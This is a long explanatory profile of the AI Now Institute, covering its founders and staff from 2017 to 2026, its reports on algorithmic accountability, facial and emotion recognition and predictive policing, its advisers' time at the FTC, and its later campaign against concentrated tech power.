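# The AI Now Institute: its researchers, reports and position on AI risk, 2017 to today

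## The founders, staff and fellows from 2017 to today

The AI Now Institute is a non-profit research organisation in New York. It studies how artificial intelligence affects work, public services and civil rights, and how much power the companies that build it hold. Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded it at New York University (NYU) in November 2017. It has not been part of a university since mid-2022. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West now lead it as co-executive directors. In late November 2026, its team page listed 21 people.

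Three terms recur in the institute's disputes with others who worry about AI. Existential risk is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Frontier safety is the testing, thresholds and safeguards that AI companies and government institutes apply to the most capable models. Concentration of power is the control of data, computing capacity, markets and policy influence by a few technology companies. AI Now focuses mainly on concentration of power and argues against putting existential risk at the centre of AI policy.

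### From a symposium to an institute

AI Now was originally the name of a free public symposium on the social and economic effects of AI "in the near-term", held by NYU's Information Law Institute and the Obama White House on 7 July 2016. Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, and Whittaker, who had founded Google's Open Research group, co-chaired it. According to NYU Law's *NYU’s Information Law Institute and White House jointly present symposium* (2016), the speakers concentrated on decisions due in the next five to ten years in social inequality, health, labour and ethics. Crawford called these "the structural issues of the present".

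The public could attend only the evening part of the symposium. According to the AI Now Institute, some 100 experts spent the day in a closed workshop, with primers on the four areas to read beforehand, and the first AI Now report came out of their discussions. The symposium was part of a White House series on the future of AI. AI Now counts four workshops in that series, while the White House counted five in its own report.

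The institute opened on 15 November 2017. NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches* names six parts of the university as partners: the schools of engineering, business, law and education, the Courant Institute of Mathematical Sciences and the Center for Data Science. Both founders joined the engineering faculty. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) was an outside partner, there to help direct the work towards the communities most affected by AI systems. The advisory board included Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a justice of the California Supreme Court; Sherrilyn Ifill, head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund; Nicole Wong, a former White House technology official; and Cynthia Dwork, a Harvard computer scientist. NYU billed the institute as the first AI research institute founded and led by women.

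Crawford gave the reason for it in a radio interview that month. Hospitals, schools and courts were adopting AI as if it posed a purely technical problem, she said, and she wanted people who knew law, sociology and history to study it as a social one. That aim largely explains whom the founders hired.

### Crawford and Whittaker

Crawford is an Australian scholar of media and technology with a doctorate from the University of Sydney. She was AI Now's director of research during the NYU era, while keeping her post at Microsoft Research, where she still works. Her best-known book, *Atlas of AI* (2021), traces AI back to the minerals, energy, labour and data that go into it. She had already used this approach in *Anatomy of an AI System*, a large map and essay made with the artist Vladan Joler, which shows everything needed to run a single Amazon Echo speaker. The work is in the permanent collection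 of the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Crawford no longer appears on AI Now's team list.

Whittaker earned a degree in rhetoric and English literature at Berkeley and started at Google in 2006, in an entry-level job. She later founded Open Research there, which worked with academics and open-source developers, and helped found M-Lab, a project that measures internet performance. In 2018 she wrote the petition, signed by more than 3,000 employees, against Project Maven, Google's contract to build machine vision for the US military's drone programme. That November she helped organise a walkout in which about 20,000 Google staff protested against the company's handling of sexual misconduct.

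Her two jobs then became hard to combine. In 2019 she publicly opposed Google's choice of Kay Coles James, the head of a conservative think tank, for an AI ethics board, and Google soon dropped the board, as Daily Maverick's *Google protest leader Meredith Whittaker is leaving the company* (2019) reports. Whittaker said she would have had to "abandon" both her work on AI ethics and her role at AI Now to stay at Google, according to a news report excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *Google walkout organizer leaves company after claims of retaliation*.

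She left Google on 15 July 2019. The walkout's organisers, writing as GoogleWalkout, published her farewell note on 16 July in *Onward! Another #GoogleWalkout Goodbye* and added that her last day had been the day before. Some biographical summaries end her time at Google in 2018, probably because they confuse her departure with the walkout, but the note rules that out by giving 10 July as her thirteenth anniversary at a company she had joined in 2006. In it she also wrote that her seat at the table had been "more about the appearance of an inclusive debate" than about fixing the company's problems.

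Meredith Whittaker later became a research professor at NYU and AI Now's faculty director. In November 2021 she joined the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, as a senior adviser on AI to its chair, Lina Khan. In September 2022 she became president of the Signal Foundation, the non-profit behind the encrypted messaging app. She remains AI Now's chief advisor.

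### Who worked there in the NYU era

The annual reports are the best source for who was on the NYU-era staff. *AI Now Report 2018* (Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues, 2018) names ten authors, and *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) names sixteen. Neither author list gives job titles.

Rashida Richardson, a lawyer who had spent three years as legislative counsel for the ACLU in New York, was AI Now's director of policy research from April 2018 to October 2020, according to her CV. She has the same title in press clips that the institute collected in 2020. She later worked in the White House science office, at the FTC as an attorney advisor to the chair, and at Mastercard as senior counsel for AI. In March 2026 she moved to the New York City mayor's office as senior advisor for technology and innovation. Jason Schultz, of NYU's law school, wrote with her about court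 challenges to government algorithms. Kak joined AI Now in 2019 as director of global policy. She had studied law in Kolkata and Oxford, and had advised Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, on privacy and net neutrality, the rule that network operators must treat all traffic alike.

The postdoctoral researchers' backgrounds varied more. Roel Dobbe was a control engineer with a Berkeley doctorate in electrical engineering and computer science. According to TU Delft, he was one of AI Now's first postdocs, from 2018 to 2020. He is now an assistant professor at Delft, where he studies the safety and fairness of algorithmic systems in energy, public administration and healthcare, according to his research page. Myers West was already a postdoc in the autumn of 2018, when she circulated a call for more. *AI Now Is Hiring Postdoctoral Researchers; Apply By November 27* (Myers West, 2018) offered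 two-year posts to scholars from a range of disciplines. Elizabeth Kaziunas is listed as an author of both reports and Theodora Dryer as an author of the second, with no rank given for either. Dryer also wrote for the institute on technology and climate, and a piece of hers from January 2022 appears on a later AI Now Institute home page.

The institute's researchers also included technologists. Inioluwa Deborah Raji, who had trained in robotics engineering at Toronto, was a technology fellow in 2020. Raji held a fellowship at Mozilla and now works at Berkeley on algorithmic auditing, which checks AI systems against their makers' promises and legal requirements. Genevieve Fried had degrees in computer science and political science from McGill and had spent summers as a developer at Microsoft. She later joined the office of Senator Chris Coons, according to TechCongress' *Genevieve Fried*.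 Varoon Mathur is an author of both annual reports and is listed years later among the independent institute's contributors. Dillon Reisman wrote a 2018 toolkit on government algorithms with Richardson but is not an author of either annual report. There is evidence of work by Fried, Mathur and Reisman, but not of their formal titles.

Others at the institute included Erin McElroy, a researcher who studied the technology landlords use on tenants and had co-founded the Anti-Eviction Mapping Project, and Joy Lisi Rankin, a historian of computing.

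### New leaders, and a slow separation

Richardson left in October 2020, and Dobbe's post ended the same year. In 2021 the FTC, a federal agency, took on Whittaker, Kak and Myers West, the three people most likely to run the institute, as advisers. Kak returned as executive director in 2022, and in the middle of that year AI Now began operating as an independent organisation. Myers West was its managing director in May 2023, according to press reports the institute collected. By early 2024 she and Kak held the same title.

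The first fellows of the independent era soon left for government or graduate school. Ben Winters joined the civil rights division of the Justice Department. Anna Lenhart, who had studied whether drug regulation could serve as a model for AI, took a university post and went on leave to the White House science office. Jai Vipra, the lead author of a report on computing power, started a doctorate at Cornell. In the update reporting these moves, the AI Now Institute also welcomed the technology journalist Brian Merchant and two people to work on European policy, Frederike Kaltheuner and Leevi Saari. Kaltheuner had headed the technology and rights division at Human Rights Watch, according to re:publica's *Frederike Kaltheuner*.

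The AI Now Institute became legally independent later than the date of mid-2022 suggests. In late 2025 it still had a fiscal sponsor, Aspiration. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that receives and administers money for a project without charitable status of its own. AI Now announced a board of directors on 27 February 2026, and in late 2026 it described itself as a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities. The two changes are very likely connected, since a 501(c)(3) charity needs a board.

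The AI Now Institute chose three board members who had advised or supported it for years. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology who writes on AI and warfare, had been its faculty advisor. Karen Hao is a journalist who wrote *Empire of AI*, a critical book about OpenAI. Veena Dubal is a law professor who studies gig workers. Their ties to the institute make them informed board members, but perhaps not inclined to question its direction.

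### The team in November 2026

The AI Now Institute's team list grew from 14 people in late 2025 to 21 in late November 2026. The table groups the 2026 list by area of work.

| Area | People and titles |
|---|---|
| Direction | Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West, co-executive directors; Kate Brennan, senior director; Meredith Whittaker, chief advisor |
| Safety, security and geopolitics | Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist; Boyan Milanov, senior research scientist; Sofia Guerra, senior advisor, safety and security; Aya Ibrahim, senior economic and national security fellow; Lis Siegel, advisor, geopolitics and global governance |
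| Data centres and communities | Alli Finn, director of community partnerships; Sophie Song, data center policy fellow |
| Healthcare | Katie Wells, senior fellow; Ajeet Singh, advisor |
| Europe and the supply chain | Leevi Saari, EU policy fellow; Frederike Kaltheuner, advisor; Boxi Wu, fellow |
| Writing and scholarship | Brian Merchant, journalist-in-residence; Britt Paris, scholar in residence |
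| Programme and operations | Aashna Agarwal, program associate; Cynthia Burns, senior operations director; Catherine Foley, communications associate |

Khlaaf specialises in checking that complex software in safety-critical systems meets its specification, and her work at AI Now focuses on AI in autonomous weapons. In September 2025, Brennan spoke for the institute when a court ruled on remedies in the government's competition case against Google. Wu studies the global supply chain of AI. The institute's recent work includes a 2026 series by Kaltheuner and Saari on how closely Europe's AI market depends on American companies.

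Much of the staff's work now consists of talking to legislators. Finn appeared before a committee of the Philadelphia City Council in October 2025. In June 2026, the AI Now Institute announced that Wells had testified to a House subcommittee on workforce protections and Myers West to the Senate Banking Committee. Agarwal appeared before New York's council in October 2026.

### From postdocs to policy fellows

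The institute has changed a lot since November 2018, when it advertised for postdoctoral scholars from a range of disciplines. In September 2026 it advertised for a local policy researcher with expertise in land use who can help a town decide whether to allow a data centre.

At NYU, the institute was a university research group with a strong legal team. Its engineers were starting academic careers, and its postdocs had two years to develop a line of research. Today's fellows hold posts named after a policy area or an industry: healthcare, data centres, national security, the European Union. Only Paris has a title that would suit a university department. The institute's stated purpose has changed in the same direction, from being "dedicated to understanding the social implications of AI technologies" in 2018 to aiming to "identify and capitalize on actionable policy windows" now.

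The change is smaller than it may appear. Myers West, Khlaaf and Wells all hold doctorates, and lawyers have had a large part in the work from the start. The institute was also involved in advocacy before it became independent. The 2018 report recommended more funding for lawsuits and labour organising, and one of its two lead authors had just helped to lead a walkout. The institute still has technical expertise, though of a different kind. Dobbe and Raji worked on the safety and auditing of systems that public bodies and companies use on ordinary people. Khlaaf's background is in engineering systems whose failure can kill people, which equips the institute to argue with AI companies about safety on technical grounds.

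The institute no longer does the slower kind of research, in which a historian or an ethnographer follows a question without knowing which bill the work will support. The change has let it work faster and won it a hearing in legislatures. But staff hired to win a policy argument have less reason to look for evidence against it, which is worth bearing in mind when reading the institute's recent work, as with any policy group's.

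### Money and independence

The institute's funding during its NYU years is less well documented than its people. Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Now Institute* lists a $1.5 million grant from the foundation Luminate, dated 2017. The entry appears twice with the same date and amount, so it is probably a single grant. Luminate grew out of Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. Omidyar Network published an account of why it had invested in the institute.

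The title page of the 2018 report lists Whittaker's affiliations as AI Now and Google, and Crawford's as AI Now and Microsoft. Two of the companies whose power the institute set out to examine therefore employed its founders. The founders disclosed this, and it plainly did not keep Whittaker quiet about Google. But it did make them dependent on the companies, as Whittaker's account of the choice Google gave her shows.

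Since mid-2022 the institute has refused money from corporate donors, including technology companies. The pledge does not cover any corporate money it may have accepted before then. Its funding now comes from foundations and, it says, is generally not earmarked for particular projects. It also states that no past or present funder or affiliated institution may dictate its areas of research or influence its findings.

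That promise covers interference, but a foundation doesn't need to dictate conclusions to a group it chose because it already liked those conclusions. The same objection applies to most think tanks.

Kak also sits on the board of the Signal Foundation, whose president is AI Now's chief advisor. The link is unsurprising, since both organisations are non-profits that campaign against commercial surveillance, but it means that their views are not independent when they agree in public about privacy.

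## The reports of the New York University years

From 2016 to 2019 AI Now published one broad report a year, with recommendations that grew more demanding. In 2016 the founders mostly asked for research. In 2017 they wanted core public agencies to stop using "black box" systems, and by 2019 they wanted governments to ban one kind of AI from important decisions.

### Research questions, then "black boxes"

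Crawford and Whittaker wrote the 2016 report with Madeleine Clare Elish, Solon Barocas, Aaron Plasek and Kadija Ferryman. It grew out of that year's closed workshop, and most of its recommendations were that governments and funders support better ways to measure AI's fairness and social effects.

The most practical recommendation was that the government make clear that neither the federal anti-hacking statute nor the main digital copyright law restricted research into AI accountability. Researchers who test websites for discrimination often create fake accounts, which breaks the sites' terms of service, and the anti-hacking statute was vague enough to make that a possible crime. In 2020 a federal court ruled that such testing was not a crime under the statute, but the researchers behind that case had sued before the workshop met.

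*AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo, Sanfilippo, Whittaker and Crawford, 2017) made ten recommendations. The first called on agencies responsible for criminal justice, healthcare, welfare and education to stop using "black box" AI. The term covered both software too complicated to understand and any model that nobody had reviewed or validated, whether an agency licensed it or built it. At a minimum, such systems were to be open to public auditing and testing, so in practice the demand was closer to a condition than a ban. Two further recommendations called on companies to test systems for bias and errors before release, publish the methods and results, and keep monitoring afterwards.

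The AI Now Institute took its evidence from other people's research. Its post *Let’s begin by removing ‘black box’ algorithms from core public agencies*, published with the report, cited a study by the news organisation ProPublica of COMPAS, software that courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Among defendants in one Florida county who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black people as higher-risk, against 23% of white people. The software's maker replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

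Both findings held up. Statisticians then proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can satisfy both standards of fairness. This complicates the 2017 recommendation, because a court can get both numbers from an audit and still not know which one should count.

Crawford based her own case for openness more on legal rights than on accuracy. She argued, in a news report excerpted in the AI Now Institute's *AI Experts Want to End Black Box Algorithms in Government*, that people deserve the same due process when software makes decisions about them as when an official does. She added that an agency can often disclose how well a system performs without disclosing its code.

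### How an algorithmic impact assessment would work

The 2017 report left open how an agency should let the public look inside its systems. Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, proposed a procedure modelled partly on the environmental impact statements that US federal agencies write. It runs as follows:

1. The agency publishes its own definition of an "automated decision system". The definition should take in the data and the people around the software, but not every spell-checker.
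2. It lists each system it uses or plans to use, with the purpose, reach, rules for use and timetable.
3. It assesses each system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to particular communities, and explains what it will do about them.
4. It publishes a plan for giving outside researchers access once the system is running, for example within six months.
5. The public comments on these documents before the agency commits itself.
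6. People who think the agency hid a system or assessed it badly can complain to an oversight body. If the agency still refuses to fix the problem, they can go to court.
7. The agency repeats the exercise on a regular schedule, perhaps every two years.

Under a 2012 agreement, the data company Palantir gave the New Orleans police its analysis platform free of charge. The city council had little chance to notice because there was no purchase to approve. In February 2018, journalists revealed that the police were using the platform for predictive policing, and the mayor's office let the contract lapse within weeks.

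The proposal would have applied even though the software was a gift, because an agency must assess a system before deployment however it acquired it. The police would have had to list the software and ask which communities its errors would hurt. An honest answer would have dealt with the department's own records, since the US Justice Department had reported in 2011 that the police used excessive force and made unconstitutional stops. Residents could have objected before the software ran and challenged any claim by Palantir that the details were a trade secret. After the launch, researchers would have compared the system's inputs and outputs, which in most cases doesn't require the source code.

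Reisman and colleagues thought the city might then have rejected the system outright. That is possible, but the police would have written the assessment themselves, and no level of expected harm automatically rules a system out. Rejection depends largely on whether there is an oversight body or a judge willing to stop a deployment.

*Algorithmic Impact Assessments* warned that assessments could become a formality, and that outside auditing could become an "unfunded tax" on researchers and communities. Its proposed remedies included money for auditors and an independent body like an inspector general's office. It also described an environmental assessment in Corpus Christi, Texas, that failed to anticipate how a highway would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood. Residents eventually won a settlement.

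In *Assembling Accountability*, Moss, Watkins and colleagues later raised that kind of failure as a general objection to impact assessments. They studied assessments in several fields and found cases where the impacts assessors measured did not match the harm people suffered. Of the ten components that *Assembling Accountability* identifies in every impact assessment regime, the 2018 proposal is strong on public access and consultation. It is weaker on method, because it would require agencies to look for bias but does not specify how to measure it or how much is acceptable.

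### New York's task force and Canada's rule

New York City had the chance to try something similar when a law of January 2018 set up a task force, which included Whittaker, to recommend how the city should handle automated decisions. The task force reported in November 2019 without ever receiving a full list of the systems that city agencies used. Its main practical result was a new officer in the mayor's administration to oversee algorithms.

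AI Now responded in December with *Confronting Black Boxes*, a "shadow report" edited by Richardson. The report describes how the city withheld information and how task force members struggled to agree on what counted as an automated decision system. It also advises other cities on how to avoid the same problems. AI Now was not a neutral observer, since one of its founders sat on the task force and it had its own procedure to promote. But other members had complained publicly about the missing information months earlier, so the central charge doesn't depend on AI Now's word. The episode also supports the order of steps in the 2018 proposal, which begins with the definition and the list.

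Canada went further with its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019 and obliges federal departments to complete an "algorithmic impact assessment" before they launch a system. Officials answer a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. At the higher levels, the department must arrange expert review and leave the final decision to a person. It must also publish the results.

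Canada's rule uses the same name as AI Now's proposal but a different method. It has the graded scale that the 2018 proposal lacks, so a department knows in advance what a risky system will require. But it has no public comment period and gives outside researchers no general right of access. Canadian officials can therefore complete the process without hearing from anyone the system affects, which AI Now had most wanted to prevent.

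The idea also spread in the United States. In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to assess AI that affects people's rights or safety before using it, and the Trump administration kept a version of the requirement a year later. AI Now was an early promoter of such assessments, and several of its former staff had worked in the federal government, so some influence is plausible. But officials could also have taken the model from environmental or privacy law.

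### The 2018 report and the court cases

Whittaker and colleagues made ten recommendations in their December 2018 report. Its title page lists ten authors, but the institute now asks readers to cite it as Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues (2018), *AI Now 2018 Report*, with Kak as an eleventh author.

The first recommendation in the AI Now Report 2018 was to regulate AI sector by sector, through agencies that already know health, education or aviation. The report argued that a national AI safety body would struggle to match that expertise. The argument suits foundation models less well than the systems of 2018, most of which did one job. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that people adapt to many uses, so the same model can fall under every agency's authority at once.

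Another recommendation was that companies selling to government waive trade secrecy where it blocks an audit. The evidence for this was strong. In Arkansas, a nurse had assessed Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, as needing 56 hours of home care a week. In 2016 an assessor used a proprietary algorithm that cut this to 32 hours, and nobody explained why. Hundreds of other disabled people lost hours. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state and won. In Houston, teachers sued over software that the school district used to decide whom to promote and dismiss. The lawsuit revealed that no district employee could explain or reproduce the software's scores. The district settled and stopped using the software.

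AI Now's researchers acknowledged that people show bias too and that agencies often buy such software to save money. A state that wants to spend less on home care can have nurses make the cuts. But with software, one faulty formula affects everyone at once, and front-line staff often lose the power to correct it.

AI Now examined cases like these in *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), produced with a race and law centre at NYU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The report covers lawsuits over disability benefits, teacher evaluation, the sentencing of young people and DNA analysis, and describes what worked for the lawyers. Ordinary due process law was useful because agencies often could not explain their own decisions. But lawyers take on the worst systems they can find, so the cases are weak evidence of how often government software goes wrong.

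The 2018 report misstates a result from the ACLU's test of Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition software, which wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to arrest photographs. The report gives an error rate of nearly 40% for non-white members and 5% for white members. The 40% figure cannot be right, because Congress had more than 100 non-white members, and 40% of them would be more than 28 people. The ACLU actually found that people of colour made up nearly 40% of the false matches and about 20% of Congress. The error rates were therefore roughly 10% for non-white members and 4% for white members, which is still a clear disparity but a much smaller one.

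### Police data and the AI workforce

Two studies from the first half of 2019 sought firmer evidence for the institute's claims about bias. *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), by Richardson, Schultz and Crawford, examined 13 US jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing tools while under investigation or court supervision for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise unlawful policing. It compared the public record of misconduct with the data available to each system, and described three jurisdictions in detail. In Chicago, it found that data from the years of unlawful policing had gone directly into the city's system. In New Orleans, it found an extremely high risk of this but no direct proof. In Maricopa County, Arizona, the evidence of misconduct was extensive, but the authorities had published too little about the software for anyone to assess it.

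Whittaker cited the study in written testimony to the House science committee. The study shows that police forces with a documented history of breaking the law were building or buying systems that learn from police records. It cannot show how common the problem is, because it covered only jurisdictions chosen for their history of police misconduct. It also lacked the training data and the predictions, so it could not measure how much the flawed records changed where officers went. An earlier simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac partly fills that gap. They fed Oakland's drug arrests into a predictive policing algorithm, and it kept sending officers back to the same Black and low-income districts, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly.

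PredPol, one of the main vendors, answered that its software used crimes reported by victims and left out arrests. That removes only part of the problem, since officers decide which complaints to record and how to classify them, and some departments have manipulated the resulting figures.

West, Whittaker and Crawford took on the industry's own staff in *Discriminating Systems* (2019), the result of a year-long review of existing research. Only 18% of authors at leading AI conferences were women, and men held more than 80% of AI professorships. Women made up 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. Black workers were 2.5% of Google's workforce and 4% at Facebook and at Microsoft. (Whittaker was still at Google, and Crawford at Microsoft.)

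These figures show that the field was heavily male and that the companies building AI employed few Black workers. The figures for women cover AI researchers, while those for Black workers cover whole companies, because the companies did not publish more detailed data. The report also argued that discrimination in the workforce and bias in the products were two aspects of the same problem. Its review of the evidence can make that link plausible but cannot test it, which would require comparing similar products built by different teams. The case for fair hiring does not depend on the link.

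### Faces, feelings and the 2019 ban

The AI Now Institute's *2019 AI Now Report* (2019), the last of its annual reports, has sixteen authors and makes twelve recommendations. Some extend earlier ideas, such as the recommendation that impact assessments also cover climate, health and the displacement of communities, although American agencies had barely tried the simpler kind. The first two recommendations are more severe than those in earlier reports.

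One recommendation was that government and business halt facial recognition in policing, schools, employment and other sensitive settings until researchers had fully studied the risks and lawmakers had adequate rules in place. The obvious objection is that almost no technology is ever "fully studied", and the report did not specify who would decide when the halt could end. It did cite with approval a 2008 Illinois statute that lets people sue companies for collecting their biometric data without permission. Kak followed this up by editing *Regulating Biometrics* (2020), a set of case studies of laws and policies on faces, fingerprints and other bodily data, from the Illinois statute to India's national identity system. Its contributors found that data protection law deals largely with consent and security, and often leaves open whether the technology should be used at all.

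Affect recognition, software that claims to detect emotions, personality or mental health, usually from a face or a voice, topped the 2019 list. The institute had asked for stringent regulation of it in 2018. A year later Crawford and colleagues wanted regulators to ban it from important decisions, such as those about job interviews, insurance prices, patients' pain and pupils' performance at school. The market was worth $12bn in 2018 and was forecast to exceed $90bn by 2024, according to figures that Verdict, a technology news site, took from the report.

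The scientific argument was already in the 2018 report. Much emotion-recognition software relies on the work of the psychologist Paul Ekman, who held that people everywhere show a few basic emotions with the same facial expressions. Lisa Feldman Barrett and other psychologists have rejected this. In a large 2019 review, Barrett and her co-authors found that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl for other reasons. If so, a system that infers anger from a scowl will be unreliable even with better cameras and more data.

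The 2019 report added tests of actual products, and Inavate's *NYU report calls for strict curbs on AI emotion-detection software* describes some of them. One researcher had run photographs of basketball players through two commercial systems. Both gave Black players more negative emotional scores than other players, and one rated them as more contemptuous even when they smiled. ProPublica had found that "aggression detectors" installed in schools and hospitals reacted to coughs. These small tests of particular products don't prove that signals of emotion can never be useful, but they are enough to argue against using such products to decide who gets a job. Fudzilla (2019) reported that the founder of a British company working on emotional-response technology supported the institute's call for curbs but warned that badly drawn limits could hamper all work in the area.

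The European Union's AI Act of 2024 did part of what AI Now had asked. It prohibits systems that infer emotions from biometric data in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. That includes two of the institute's four examples, job interviews and school performance. The prohibition does not cover insurance pricing, though the Act treats emotion recognition elsewhere as high-risk. The medical exception could allow the pain assessments that Crawford and colleagues wanted to stop. The Act also does not ban the police from using the technology on suspects.

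There is no good evidence that the 2019 report caused the ban. The European Commission's first draft of the Act, published sixteen months later, contained no such prohibition. The EU's data protection authorities asked for one in June 2021, European campaign groups pressed for it, and the European Parliament added it to its version in 2023. The Act's preamble cites the technology's "limited reliability", "lack of specificity" and "limited generalisability", the three failings that Barrett and her co-authors had listed in their review. The most likely explanation is that AI Now and the EU's legislators drew on the work of the same psychologists, and that AI Now did so first.

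## Advice to the Federal Trade Commission and the campaign against concentrated power

The NYU-era reports mostly called for government to restrict particular uses of AI, such as emotion recognition in job interviews. From 2021, AI Now's leaders paid more attention to the companies behind the technology, and three of them worked for about a year at the Federal Trade Commission, which polices those companies.

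### What the FTC can do about AI

The FTC has no special power over AI and relies mainly on two old statutes. The FTC Act prohibits unfair methods of competition and unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. The Clayton Act lets the agency challenge mergers that may substantially reduce competition. A practice is unfair to consumers if it causes them substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by its benefits. A company therefore risks a deception case if it exaggerates what its AI can do, and an unfairness case if its software injures people in this way.

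In December 2021 the FTC sued to stop Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from buying the chip designer Arm, and Nvidia gave up two months later. In March 2022 WW, the former Weight Watchers, settled charges that it had collected children's data without their parents' permission. It had to delete the data and any algorithms built from them, and pay $1.5m. The FTC could fine WW only because a separate children's privacy law allows it. The agency usually can't impose a fine for a first offence under the FTC Act alone.

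### Three advisers and the objections to them

On 19 November 2021, the FTC announced that it had appointed Whittaker, Kak and Myers West as senior advisors on AI, with Whittaker advising the chair, Lina Khan. They joined an informal AI Strategy Group that worked with the agency's technologists. Bloomberg Law's *FTC Chair Khan Brings on AI Policy Advice From NYU Researchers* (2021) described the hires as a likely sign of tougher regulation of technologies such as facial recognition. Whittaker left in September 2022, and the other two stayed until about the end of that year.

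There is little public evidence of what they did. In a letter to Republican senators, the FTC said its unpaid experts wrote memos, summarised technical research for case teams and could question engineers at companies under investigation, but could not set policy. Fox News later quoted a passage on enforcement work that the agency had added to Kak's and Myers West's job descriptions in August 2022. That passage closely matches the letter, so the two were almost certainly among the unpaid experts.

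In June 2022, the FTC sent Congress a report on using AI against online harms. In *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan Regarding Combatting Online Harms Through Innovation*, Khan (2022) thanked a staff lawyer, Michael Atleson, for writing most of it. Fox News found that a 2022 report to Congress, probably this one, credited people from AI Now, so they seem to have contributed without being the main writers.

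There is no public evidence that they were involved in the Nvidia or WW cases. In August 2022 the agency began work on a rule about commercial surveillance and automated decisions, which was close to AI Now's agenda. Khan left office in January 2025 without proposing one. The FTC began an inquiry into the market power of cloud providers in March 2023, after all three had left, and none of them is among the eleven staff credited.

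Their time there had a more visible effect on AI Now. Its next major report drew on that experience and included a separate chapter on competition law.

One objection to the appointments concerned the FTC's use of unpaid experts in general. The FTC Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2022) found that the programme lacked a comprehensive system of controls and that recruitment was neither uniform nor transparent. In the House Oversight Committee's *Comer, Oversight Republicans Question FTC Over Use of Unpaid Consultants* (2022), Republicans asked how Khan kept outsiders away from policymaking. Khan answered in *Questions for the Record* (2022) that federal law lets agencies retain consultants. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTC Under Khan Faulted by Watchdog on Hiring Unpaid Experts* (2022), the practice began late in the first Trump administration and Khan expanded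 it.

Fox News raised the other objection and named AI Now. It counted five people from the institute who had advised the FTC, and pointed to donors that AI Now shared with other groups Khan had recruited from. It also noted that the FTC adopted a policy on biometric data about a month after AI Now called for stricter rules. The timing is weak evidence of influence, since the agency had already made a photo app delete its facial recognition models in 2021. The worry about recruitment is more serious. The FTC never advertised the unpaid posts, gave advisers confidential information when their work required it, and drew several of them from one small group with firm views on the companies the agency investigates. Ethics checks and non-disclosure agreements limit misuse of the information but don't broaden the range of advice the agency receives.

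### *Confronting Tech Power*

*AI Now 2023 Landscape* (Kak and Myers West, 2023), known by its subtitle, *Confronting Tech Power*, came out that April. It argues that the core problem with AI is the concentration of power and that a few companies hold three advantages.

Companies that track the most people can use the data to build better consumer products, and they buy other companies to get more of it. Only a handful of firms own the data centres that large models need, so start-ups rent computing power from the companies they hope to challenge. Kak and Myers West call these start-ups "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech". The large companies can also put pressure on rivals that depend on them, and Kak and Myers West cite Microsoft's threat to restrict Bing search data for customers building competing chatbots. The profits pay for more servers, acquisitions and lobbying. Politicians who see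 these companies as assets in a race with China are reluctant to restrain them.

Kak and Myers West argue that audits would not break this loop, because an audit checks how a system performs without changing the business model. There is no agreement on which harms auditors should look for, so whoever runs the audit can choose the least threatening ones. Deloitte had already offered to use its own methods for audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. Outside audits also leave journalists and researchers to find the harm, and a rich company can treat the paperwork as a cost of doing business. The report notes that Microsoft supported a Washington state law prescribing audits of facial recognition when campaigners wanted to ban police use.

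This was a marked change for an institute that had promoted algorithmic impact assessments in 2018. *Confronting Tech Power* lists them among measures that take up too much political energy, though it allows for them alongside firm prohibitions. The criticism is fair where assessments replace rules. But the report also calls for companies to prove their products safe before release, which requires tests, standards and someone to check the results. If nobody can define harm well enough for an audit, a regulator who has to approve a product faces the same problem.

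The structural remedies include:

- limits on how much data companies may collect, to shrink their advantage as well as protect privacy;
- merger reviews that count control of data as a form of market power;
- the package of antitrust bills from the 2021–22 Congress;
- prohibitions on some uses, such as emotion recognition and automated hiring and firing;
- duties for the original developers of general-purpose models, and not only for the businesses that adapt them.

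The last of these has had the clearest result. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and adds safety duties for developers of the most powerful ones. AI Now had published a brief arguing that the Act should cover general-purpose models, but the European Parliament was already considering this. The main antitrust bills had expired with the previous Congress before the report came out.

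Kak still prefers rules to penalties. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay between $12bn and $17.1bn to settle claims that it had designed addictive products it knew were harmful to children. She told Democracy Now! in *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026) that governments could not rely on fines or lawsuits after the harm had happened.

### *Artificial Power*

The second Landscape report, *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), followed on 3 June 2025. It begins with what it calls "AI's False Gods", the beliefs that make the industry's expansion seem inevitable. One is that machines with general human-level intelligence are close, and another is that the United States must beat China to them. These beliefs justify enormous spending on data centres and models, often with government help, although the business models are shaky.

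The spending also makes jobs, pensions and public plans depend on AI. Once enough of them do, politicians may decide that the companies are too big to fail. Equity, a technology podcast, describes the report as an attack on that "myth". Companies that need to recover their money also push AI into workplaces and public services, where the people it affects often have no say. Brennan and colleagues want workers, tenants and local campaigners to organise and contest AI where it reaches them, and legislators to put the burden of proof on companies.

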